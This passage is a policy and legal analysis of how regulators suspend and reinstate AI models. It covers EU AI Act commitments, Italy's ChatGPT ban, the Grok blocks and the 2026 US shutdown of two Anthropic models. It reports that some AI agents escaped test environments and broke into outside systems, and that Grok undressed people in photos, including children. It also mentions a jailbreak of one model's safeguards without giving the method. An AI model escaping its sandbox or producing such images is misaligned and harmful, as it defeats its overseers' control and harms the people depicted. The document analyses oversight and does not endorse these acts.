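Interim measures also require a suspected breach, so the Commission, unlike a national authority under Article 82, could not use them against a model that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. It would have to rely on Article 93 instead.

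The regulation sets no time limit for an interim order and no test for lifting it. A provider that removed the danger within a week would have to persuade the Commission to reconsider, or go to court.

### Commitments as a way back

The last paragraph of Article 93 contains the closest thing to a return decision. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can start a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies offer to change their behaviour to end a case without a formal finding that they broke the law.

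If criminals have been using a model to help them break into hospital networks, its provider might commit to making the model refuse such requests, checking security researchers' identities before giving them access, and paying an outside laboratory to try to bypass the new safeguards every three months. The Commission could accept these commitments and close the matter.

Because the dialogue comes before the request, commitments are mainly a way to avoid a withdrawal. If the model is already off the market, the Commission could presumably start another dialogue, accept commitments and drop its request. But Article 93 does not require it to do so, and the Commission has no deadline for answering the provider.

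The Commission can also accept a commitment before there is any evidence that it works. In the hospital example, the Commission could declare that it has no further grounds for action before the laboratory has run its first test. Making the test part of the commitment and returning the model in stages would be safer.

The AI Office has to verify that a provider keeps its commitments, since Article 93 does not assign this task to anyone. It monitors providers and can request information and evaluate models, but it may not have enough staff. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The AI Office could reduce the burden by requiring providers to pay for independent tests and send it the results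 directly.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, if the measures the Commission requested prove ineffective, if the Commission closed the case on the basis of misleading information, or if the systemic risk changes significantly. The second ground is valuable because the Commission can act even when the provider has done everything asked of it. But reopening is optional and returns the case to the start of the fining procedure.

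Breaking a commitment is not clearly a ground for a fine in itself, because Article 101 penalises failure to comply with a measure the Commission requested, and a commitment is offered by the provider. The Commission might treat the breach as an infringement of the Act, or formally request the same measure and fine the provider for refusing. Article 75b, on AI systems under the AI Office, expressly allows fines for breaking a commitment and requires the office to publish its decision, but Article 93 does neither.

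### Recalling weights that people have downloaded

A provider that has licensed a model's weights to a few cloud companies can require them to delete their copies if its contracts allow this, but it has no such power over members of the public who have downloaded the weights.

The Commission could still ask the provider to warn known users and stop releasing updates. This might work fairly well on established companies, because they have legal departments and prefer maintained software.

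The provider might comply with a recall even if thousands of copies remain in use. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return or disabling, so an honest attempt may be enough. The Commission could hardly fine a provider for negligently failing to do something impossible. It would have a better case if the provider had originally released the weights without properly assessing the risk. The Act excuses open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose a systemic risk.

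A decision to allow an open-weight model back on the market would have little effect, because people could have kept using the old version during the suspension. But the Commission can evaluate such a model more easily, because it can download the weights without the provider's help.

The Commission can therefore achieve far more before a developer releases a model's weights than afterwards. But its powers are least certain before release, because the Act largely exempts research and development. The first test of those powers now centres on that exemption.

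### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and breached the hosting platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had briefed the Commission before going public, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

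By early September the Commission had sent its first formal information requests to developers it did not name, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). On 9 October it convened a special meeting of its AI scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

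The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open them that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had sent only requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies".

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply, because both incidents happened during testing. Two provisions support them. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that companies use only for research before release. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, both provisions limit the Act to models on the EU market.

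The strongest support for applying the Act before a model's release is in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. That wording would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) offers some further support. It describes an exception for models that providers build into their own systems for purely internal use, but says the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. However, it is unclear whether a test counts as that kind of use.

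The exemption in Article 2(8) also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents reached real computer systems, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape from a test environment doesn't fit that definition well.

The answer may differ between the two companies. The exemption for work before release should not apply to a model that was already on sale in the EU when the company tested it. The lawyers' argument is much stronger for an unreleased model, but the Commission could still examine whether the company had adequately assessed the risks of developing models similar to those it already sold.

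The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, after both companies had disclosed their incidents. The implementing regulation allows fines for up to five years after the conduct, but does not address conduct from before the Commission had this power. A company could argue that it should not face a penalty that was not in force when it acted. That defence would be weaker if its test environments were still poorly sealed in August 2026.

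A stop order would not address this kind of incident well, because the agents broke out during tests, and a company that withdrew its model from the EU market could keep testing it internally. A binding commitment to isolate test environments and let outside experts inspect them would address the danger more directly.

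## Orders against chatbots by data protection and communications authorities

National authorities were using laws on personal data and online content to stop chatbots before the Commission gained its powers over models. Italy stopped ChatGPT in March 2023, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026. All three countries restored access within about a month, apparently without first testing the chatbot's answers or images. Italy did, however, publish a list of what OpenAI had to do before ChatGPT could return, which California never did for Cruise.

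### Two ways to stop a chatbot

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data, meaning almost any use of information about identifiable people. Under Article 58(2)(f), a national data protection authority can temporarily or permanently limit such processing, or ban it. A chatbot can hardly run without personal data, because developers train it on web pages that name people, and users type in details about themselves and others. An order to stop processing the data of people in Italy therefore amounts to an order to stop offering the chatbot there. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

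Some communications authorities can instead have a service blocked in their country. Unlike a processing ban, a block can work even if the company ignores the authority. People can often get around either measure with a VPN.

The GDPR has no procedure for lifting a processing ban, so the Italian authority had to devise its own.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in OpenAI's ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. The Garante Privacy, Italy's data protection authority, opened an inquiry after seeing press reports, and soon looked well beyond the bug. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its final decision in the case, lists four suspected breaches:

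- OpenAI had not properly told people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, how it collected and used their data.
- It had no legal basis for training its models on personal data.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it meant the service for people over 13.

The Garante's president signed the stop order alone on 30 March, under an urgent procedure, and the board ratified it on 8 April. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to reply, according to *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023). OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy, where ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users.

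Lawyers criticized the order. Wery (2023), in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, called it thinly reasoned and thought it did not address the main questions AI raises under the GDPR. Carlo Blengino, quoted in a mailing-list post by Benedetto (2023), objected that the order gave no reason why the president could not wait for the board.

Blengino had a point, since waiting a few days for a board meeting would probably have done little harm. ChatGPT had been public for four months, and OpenAI had already fixed the bug, which had potentially affected only 440 users in Italy. The other suspected breaches were still a good reason to act, because they were continuing and potentially concerned anyone in Italy with public information online.

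### Nine conditions for the return

The board met OpenAI's managers by video on 5 April. OpenAI offered to make changes and asked the Garante to lift the order. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend it on conditions, which it set out in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023):

| What OpenAI had to do | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI reported doing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain publicly how it trained on personal data and what rights people had | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and help pages |
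| 2. Let people object to its use of their data, even if they had never used ChatGPT | 30 April | Added a form and an email address |
| 3. Let people correct false information about them, or erase it if correction was technically impossible | 30 April | Took requests by form or email, and went on researching correction |
| 4. Show users the privacy notice before they registered or returned | 30 April | Added links and a pop-up window |
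| 5. Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Relied on "legitimate interest" instead |
| 6. Let users keep their conversations out of training | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
| 7. Ask users their age and exclude minors | 30 April | Excluded under-13s, and admitted older minors who said a parent had agreed |
| 8. Plan proper age verification, then introduce it | 31 May for the plan, 30 September to start | Listed options in May and chose a supplier in September |
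| 9. Run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed newspaper notices and an interview without agreeing on them first |

OpenAI had to meet only the first seven conditions before ChatGPT could return. On 28 April it told the Garante that it had met them, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again the same day, according to The Hill's *OpenAI* (2023). The service had been unavailable there for about four weeks.

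The Garante's April order suspended the ban automatically from the day OpenAI met the seven conditions, so no second decision was needed. In practice, OpenAI could switch ChatGPT back on once it believed it had met them, at the risk of a new ban if the Garante disagreed. Anyone could check most of the conditions by opening the website, which reduced this risk.

OpenAI only loosely met two of the seven conditions. The Garante had asked for an age gate that excluded minors, but OpenAI's gate admitted teenagers who ticked a box, and a twelve-year-old could get through by entering a false birth year. OpenAI also had no reliable way to correct what the model said about a person, though the condition accepted erasure instead. The Garante welcomed the changes anyway and pressed OpenAI for the age verification and the campaign, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then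 withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

The two later conditions went less smoothly. On 15 May, OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers, one of which also ran an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer. Three days later, the Garante objected strongly that it had not agreed to the notices or the interview. OpenAI then offered television and radio messages, which the Garante judged unlikely to reach enough people.

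OpenAI named Yoti as its age verification supplier on 29 September, one day before the system was due to start. Yoti could check an identity document or estimate a user's age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years. An error of that size could easily put a 12-year-old on the wrong side of the age limit.

OpenAI had met the first seven conditions in 17 days, while it was shut out of Italy. The Garante lost its leverage when ChatGPT returned, which probably explains part of the difference in compliance afterwards, but a national media campaign and reliable age checks were also harder than publishing forms. The Garante could have reduced the problem by approving the campaign plan before ChatGPT returned and leaving only the broadcasts for later.

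### The fine and the court ruling

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Of this, €9 million was for training without an established legal basis, informing people poorly and lacking age checks, and €320,000 was for failing to report the March 2023 bug to it. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for falling short on the information campaign that the Garante had made a condition of ChatGPT's return.

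The decision did not resolve the issue of ChatGPT's false statements about people. The Garante said the legal question was far from settled and OpenAI's technical measures were still developing. In May of that year, a task force of European data protection authorities had concluded that warning users about unreliable answers was useful but did not release OpenAI from the GDPR's accuracy rule. The Garante passed the part of the case about false statements to the Irish data protection authority.

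One of the faults behind the ban was thus still unresolved a year and a half after ChatGPT returned. It is hard to blame the Garante, because no developer could make a language model fully accurate. If the Garante had insisted on full accuracy, ChatGPT might never have come back. It instead asked for a way to report and remove falsehoods, which was achievable but did not stop the model from producing new ones.

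In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole fine because the Garante had no power to impose it. Under the GDPR, a company generally answers for its business across the EU to the authority of the country where it has its main EU office. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base on 15 February 2024, after the Garante had started the proceedings that led to the fine but before it decided the case. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, but Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that it should have sent the entire case to Ireland.

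The court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, as the legal scholars Christakis and Monga point out in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The penalty for the failed campaign was lifted for a reason unrelated to the campaign. The Garante had taken the decision off its website after the court provisionally suspended the fine in 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The removal matters because the decision describes in detail how OpenAI responded to each condition.

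The ruling affects future bans, not the 2023 one, which the Garante imposed when OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU. For a service offered across the EU, the Garante would now normally have to leave the matter to the Irish authority. It could still act alone under Article 66 if people's rights needed urgent protection, but such measures apply only in Italy and last at most three months. That would be long enough for a ban like the one in 2023, but not if the company refused to change anything.

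### Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante had issued a similar order against Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend, eight weeks before it stopped ChatGPT. Replika's US developer, Luka, had no effective way to keep children out, and the Garante was also concerned about emotionally vulnerable adults. In June 2023 the Garante suspended the order, allowing Replika to return on much the same basis as ChatGPT, with conditions that included an age gate and clearer privacy information.

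In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million and found that Replika's age checks were still deficient. Age checks had been central to the original order, so Replika seems to have been allowed back without a lasting fix for the problem that led to its removal. In July 2026 the Garante also fined the US operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000 for failings that included its protection of minors and its age checks, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

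In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek what personal data they collected and where they kept it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante banned them from processing Italian users' data with immediate effect. It does not appear to have lifted the ban or published conditions for lifting it.

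Listing conditions is of little use when a company denies that it has to meet them, as DeepSeek did. DeepSeek's apps disappeared from the Italian app stores, but the company had also published its model weights. The ban covered the DeepSeek companies' own processing, so an Italian firm could still run the model on its own computers, subject to its own duties under the GDPR.

### The blocks on Grok

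In late 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok did so, and users spread at least 23,000 sexual images of children on X, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). X first limited image generation to paying subscribers. The British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called it "insulting" that people could still use the feature if they paid (Michigan Public, 2026).

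Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026. According to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*, it used a 2020 ministerial regulation on private online services and asked X to explain itself. Malaysia followed a day later. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, attributes the speed partly to both governments' experience blocking pornography and gambling sites, which meant they already had the legal powers and technical means. The Philippines, which had similar experience, announced a ban on 15 January.

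Malaysia had given X more warning. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) sent formal notices on 3 and 8 January that demanded safeguards against images that could break section 233 of the country's communications law, which covers obscene and offensive content. In its replies, X relied mainly on users to report such images. The MCMC found this inadequate because it did not address how Grok itself worked, according to TechNode Global (2026). The regulator said Grok would stay blocked until X had effective safeguards, and that it was open to talks "subject to demonstrable compliance". The block covered Grok but not the rest of X, according to Malaysia's national news agency (Bernama, 2026).

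In mid-January X announced that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Officials in Malaysia met X's representatives on 21 January, and the regulator lifted the block two days later. It relied on X's explanations and its "initial confirmation" that the safeguards were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). In its statement, the regulator promised to keep monitoring Grok but did not mention any test of its own. It had asked X to demonstrate compliance twelve days before lifting the block, but it seems to have accepted X's assurances instead.

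Indonesia began restoring access to Grok on 1 February, three weeks after the block. X had sent the communications minister a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal rules and an incident response procedure. The ministry said it would check these measures after restoring access and could block Grok again if X broke its promises, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. The letter apparently set out "concrete plans", so some of the safeguards may not have existed when Grok came back.

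In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on xAI's platform. People could have made some of these images before January, so the report is weak evidence that the new safeguards had failed. It is better evidence that xAI had not removed existing images. A regulator could have made their removal a condition for Grok's return.

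Britain and the EU kept Grok available while they investigated. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, needs a court order to block a service, and the court must find the block appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. The European Commission opened its inquiry under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). More than ten months later, Vergnolle still described the case as a test of whether the EU could enforce that law.

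A slower inquiry may produce better evidence, but it left the people in the photographs unprotected in the meantime. The Asian blocks seem to have given X a reason to act quickly, although pressure from other governments and bad publicity did too.

### What a published list gives each side

Twelve days after the ban, the Garante published seven conditions for ChatGPT's return, so OpenAI knew what it had to do and could start at once. The Garante would then have struggled to justify keeping ChatGPT out over a condition it added later. Other developers could also read the conditions and fix their own privacy notices before the Garante acted against them.

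Specific instructions gave the Garante a clearer basis for enforcement because it could compare them with what OpenAI had done. It used its instruction on the information campaign to justify a fine. Journalists and users could make the same comparison. By contrast, X's letter to the Indonesian minister publicly described broad types of measures, so outsiders could not easily tell whether X had kept its word.

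Publishing conditions early is risky because the authority may not yet understand the problem. The Garante wrote its list long before it finished investigating, so it reserved the right to order more. A company could then meet every condition and still face new demands, which makes the list less useful to it. The Garante also bore more of the responsibility if the conditions proved inadequate, because it set them itself, whereas a model provider can offer its own binding commitments to the European Commission.

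A list may also lead an authority to favour requirements that are easy to check. Anyone can see whether a website has an opt-out form, but finding out how often a chatbot invents facts about people takes careful testing. The Garante asked for the form and could have added a simple measurement, such as asking ChatGPT about several hundred people before and after the changes and publishing the share of answers with false claims. The result would have been informative even if some false claims remained.

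Malaysian officials could have run a useful test of Grok quite cheaply. They could have photographed consenting adults and asked Grok to undress them in the photos, using several hundred different requests in Malay and English, on X and in the separate app. If Grok refused nearly all of them, the officials could have restored access and repeated the test a month later. They could not safely have tested for sexual images of children in the same way, because creating such images is a serious crime in many countries. Results for adults would have been only indirect evidence about children.

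### Legal compliance and safety

These authorities decided whether a chatbot complied with privacy or content law, neither of which covers whether a system is safe overall. None of the Garante's nine conditions required testing ChatGPT's medical advice or whether it would help a fraudster. ChatGPT could have met all nine and still been dangerous in ways the Garante had no power to consider, so its return to Italy was not proof that it was safe.

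This describes the law fairly, but it is a weak criticism of the authorities. The EU had no AI Act in 2023, so without a privacy order there would probably have been no order at all. If the Garante had demanded general safety tests, OpenAI could have challenged the demand as outside the GDPR. Privacy law also covers some safety problems, including false accusations against named people and risks to children.

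The objection applies much less to Grok, because the illegal images were themselves the harm. Malaysia and Indonesia were asking the right question, whether Grok would still undress people in images, and the law allowed them to keep it blocked until they had an answer. But they had no evidence from anyone other than X.

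## The 2026 US suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government for the first time used export controls to shut down a widely used AI model. The developer, Anthropic, had the model back online in less than three weeks. But unlike Italy's data protection authority in the ChatGPT case, the Commerce Department never published a list of what Anthropic had to do.

### From release to shutdown

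Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that, according to the company, finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told senior officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90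 minutes to take both models down.

A legal order followed that demand at 5:21 p.m., in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model. It threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reasons, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in News Times. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

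| Date in 2026 | Step | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | The department exempts listed organisations | Nobody | More than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls | Nobody yet | The same institutions |
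| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | The public | Approved US organisations |

The order did not match the danger well, because it restricted users by nationality when the jailbreak was a risk whoever used it. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while harmless foreign users lost access. The order stopped the jailbreak only because Anthropic had no way to block foreign users alone.

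The shutdown also took the models away from people who were using them for protection. After weeks of negotiation, the EU had secured an offer of access to Mythos, then lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that a British member of parliament said hospitals and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. The Commerce Department has not published a comparison of the harm of losing the models with the danger of leaving them online.

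### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS can do this if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

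Companies call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter. BIS regularly sends them privately to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was much broader, covering every foreign person, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It did not identify a military intelligence use.

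Lawyers also doubt that using a hosted model is an export. If an accountant in Toronto asks Fable 5, running on a server in Virginia, to check a spreadsheet, the answer goes to Toronto but the model's weights stay in Virginia. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that those opinions are still on the BIS website. It adds that Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have that power.

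Suppose the accountant is a Canadian living in Ohio on a work visa. Under export law's *deemed export* rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the accountant sees only the model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that, in 2016, BIS said merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

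The government's best reply may be that access could give away some of the technology through *distillation*, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign laboratories copy its models this way. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software, where programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule excludes that version. The comparison isn't exact, since distillation may be easier. But because distillation takes so many questions, it would justify limiting each customer's use more readily than banning every foreigner.

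The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has proposed another theory, that a single answer from a model could be controlled technology if someone needed it to build a controlled item. That theory fits a working cyberattack tool better than a spreadsheet the model has checked. But the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

The order's procedure is also in doubt. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether the department had gone through the public notice and interagency process in section 4817(b)(2). Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked who would decide on restoring access and by what criteria. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order had not undergone interagency review and did not need to, according to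 S&P Global (2026).

The first legal challenge came on 23 June from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It sued the government, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the order went beyond the export statute and invoked the *major questions doctrine*, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance.

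The court does not appear to have ruled on whether the order was lawful. The department withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed the urgent need for an injunction and may have left the court with nothing to decide. Legion could argue that the case should continue because the government can reimpose the controls at any time, and US courts are wary of letting a defendant end a case by temporarily stopping the disputed conduct. Until a court rules, BIS can threaten other developers with the same kind of letter. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

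### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". According to David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Kessler later said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call", and the Korean outlet Digital Today reported that the administration had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings before it acted.

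Officials may also have acted on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, citing a person familiar with the matter. If so, a rule about foreign users makes more sense. But the evidence is not public, and Anthropic said officials had not raised the suspicion with the company.

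In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said it had seen the jailbreak uncover only a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It later reported that, in its tests, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and Anthropic said every model it tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

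These tests are Anthropic's own, but outside experts reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and called the government's response "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". More than a hundred security leaders signed an open letter making a similar argument.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the order protected nobody from what Amazon had demonstrated, because foreigners could get the same help elsewhere. But the tests cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained. Officials also had reason to worry about what a more determined attacker might get from the same jailbreak, because the model behind the safeguards was much more capable. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities. To settle the question, someone outside the company would have had to spend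 a few days trying to extract something worse. If anyone in the government did this before 12 June, the results are not public.

The two sides also had no common scale for judging a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed one and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still needs and how easily others could find the technique. Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would have let the two sides argue more precisely on 12 June about how serious the jailbreak was, but governments would still have to decide what score justifies a shutdown.

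The government may also have treated Anthropic more harshly because of an earlier dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. Without published reasons, outsiders can't rule one out, which also hurts the government if its reasons were good.

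### How the models came back

The letter of 12 June provided a formal route to reinstatement by explaining how to apply for a licence. But that procedure is designed for a shipment to a known buyer, and Fable 5 had too many users to approve one by one. Licensing would also have involved more agencies than the shutdown did, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, while BIS can send an "is informed" letter without their approval. Lutnick instead lifted the controls with two more letters, after two weeks of almost daily talks.

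The first, on 26 June, let more than 100 US companies and agencies, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that he kept the right to change the list "at any time".

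Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. The government knew who would be using it, and the choice of users was itself a safeguard. Returning it first was a sensible partial step, much like letting a robotaxi company back onto quiet streets before freeways. But this provided no evidence about the safeguards on Fable 5, which anyone could use.

The main technical evidence for Fable 5 is in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so nearly all of it rests on the company's account:

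- Anthropic trained a new classifier, or filter, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it doesn't state how many attempts it tested.
- In the few cases that get through, Anthropic says, the answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.
- The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that Fable 5 can't.
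- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing advanced models, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, its researchers agree that both sets are "extraordinarily strong".

The CAISI tests are the most valuable evidence because CAISI has no product to sell. But if the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, as Anthropic says in its summary of the tests, it isn't clear why the government had to shut the model down or what the new classifier changed. CAISI may have meant that the safeguards were strong overall but had one gap, which the classifier closed. The full results could show whether this is true, but the public has only Anthropic's two-word summary.

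The repair causes more false alarms, and a programmer whose harmless request sets off the filter gets an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic could have blocked the technique completely by refusing every question about software security, but Fable 5 would then have been useless to the people who fix flaws. A regulator that looked only at the block rate would encourage developers to refuse more harmless requests. It would also need the false alarm rate, which Anthropic has not published.

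Lutnick withdrew the controls in his second letter, on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models, to share new safeguards for independent testing, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

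Most of these promises concern future models and future attacks. They may make the next incident easier to handle, but they are not evidence that anyone had fixed this one. Officials seem to have valued them anyway. In September, Lutnick explained why the administration now trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). This offhand remark in an interview suggests that the company's cooperation mattered as well as the classifier. Candour also mattered in Cruise's case, but the DMV had found a misrepresentation in that case, and the public record contains no comparable finding against Anthropic.

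The government can reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. The exact terms of the commitments are also secret. Anthropic's customers can't judge how likely another shutdown is, and other developers can't tell what they would have to do to end one.

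The government also kept some influence after the legal controls ended. On 1 July, Anthropic was still "coordinating" with it on which other organisations, in the US and abroad, could use Mythos 5.

### The voluntary framework and state laws

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the security of advanced AI. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. A classified testing process would determine which models the framework covered.

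The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unpublished in mid-October. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The executive order covers review before release, but outsiders can't check whether the framework also has rules for suspending or reinstating released models.

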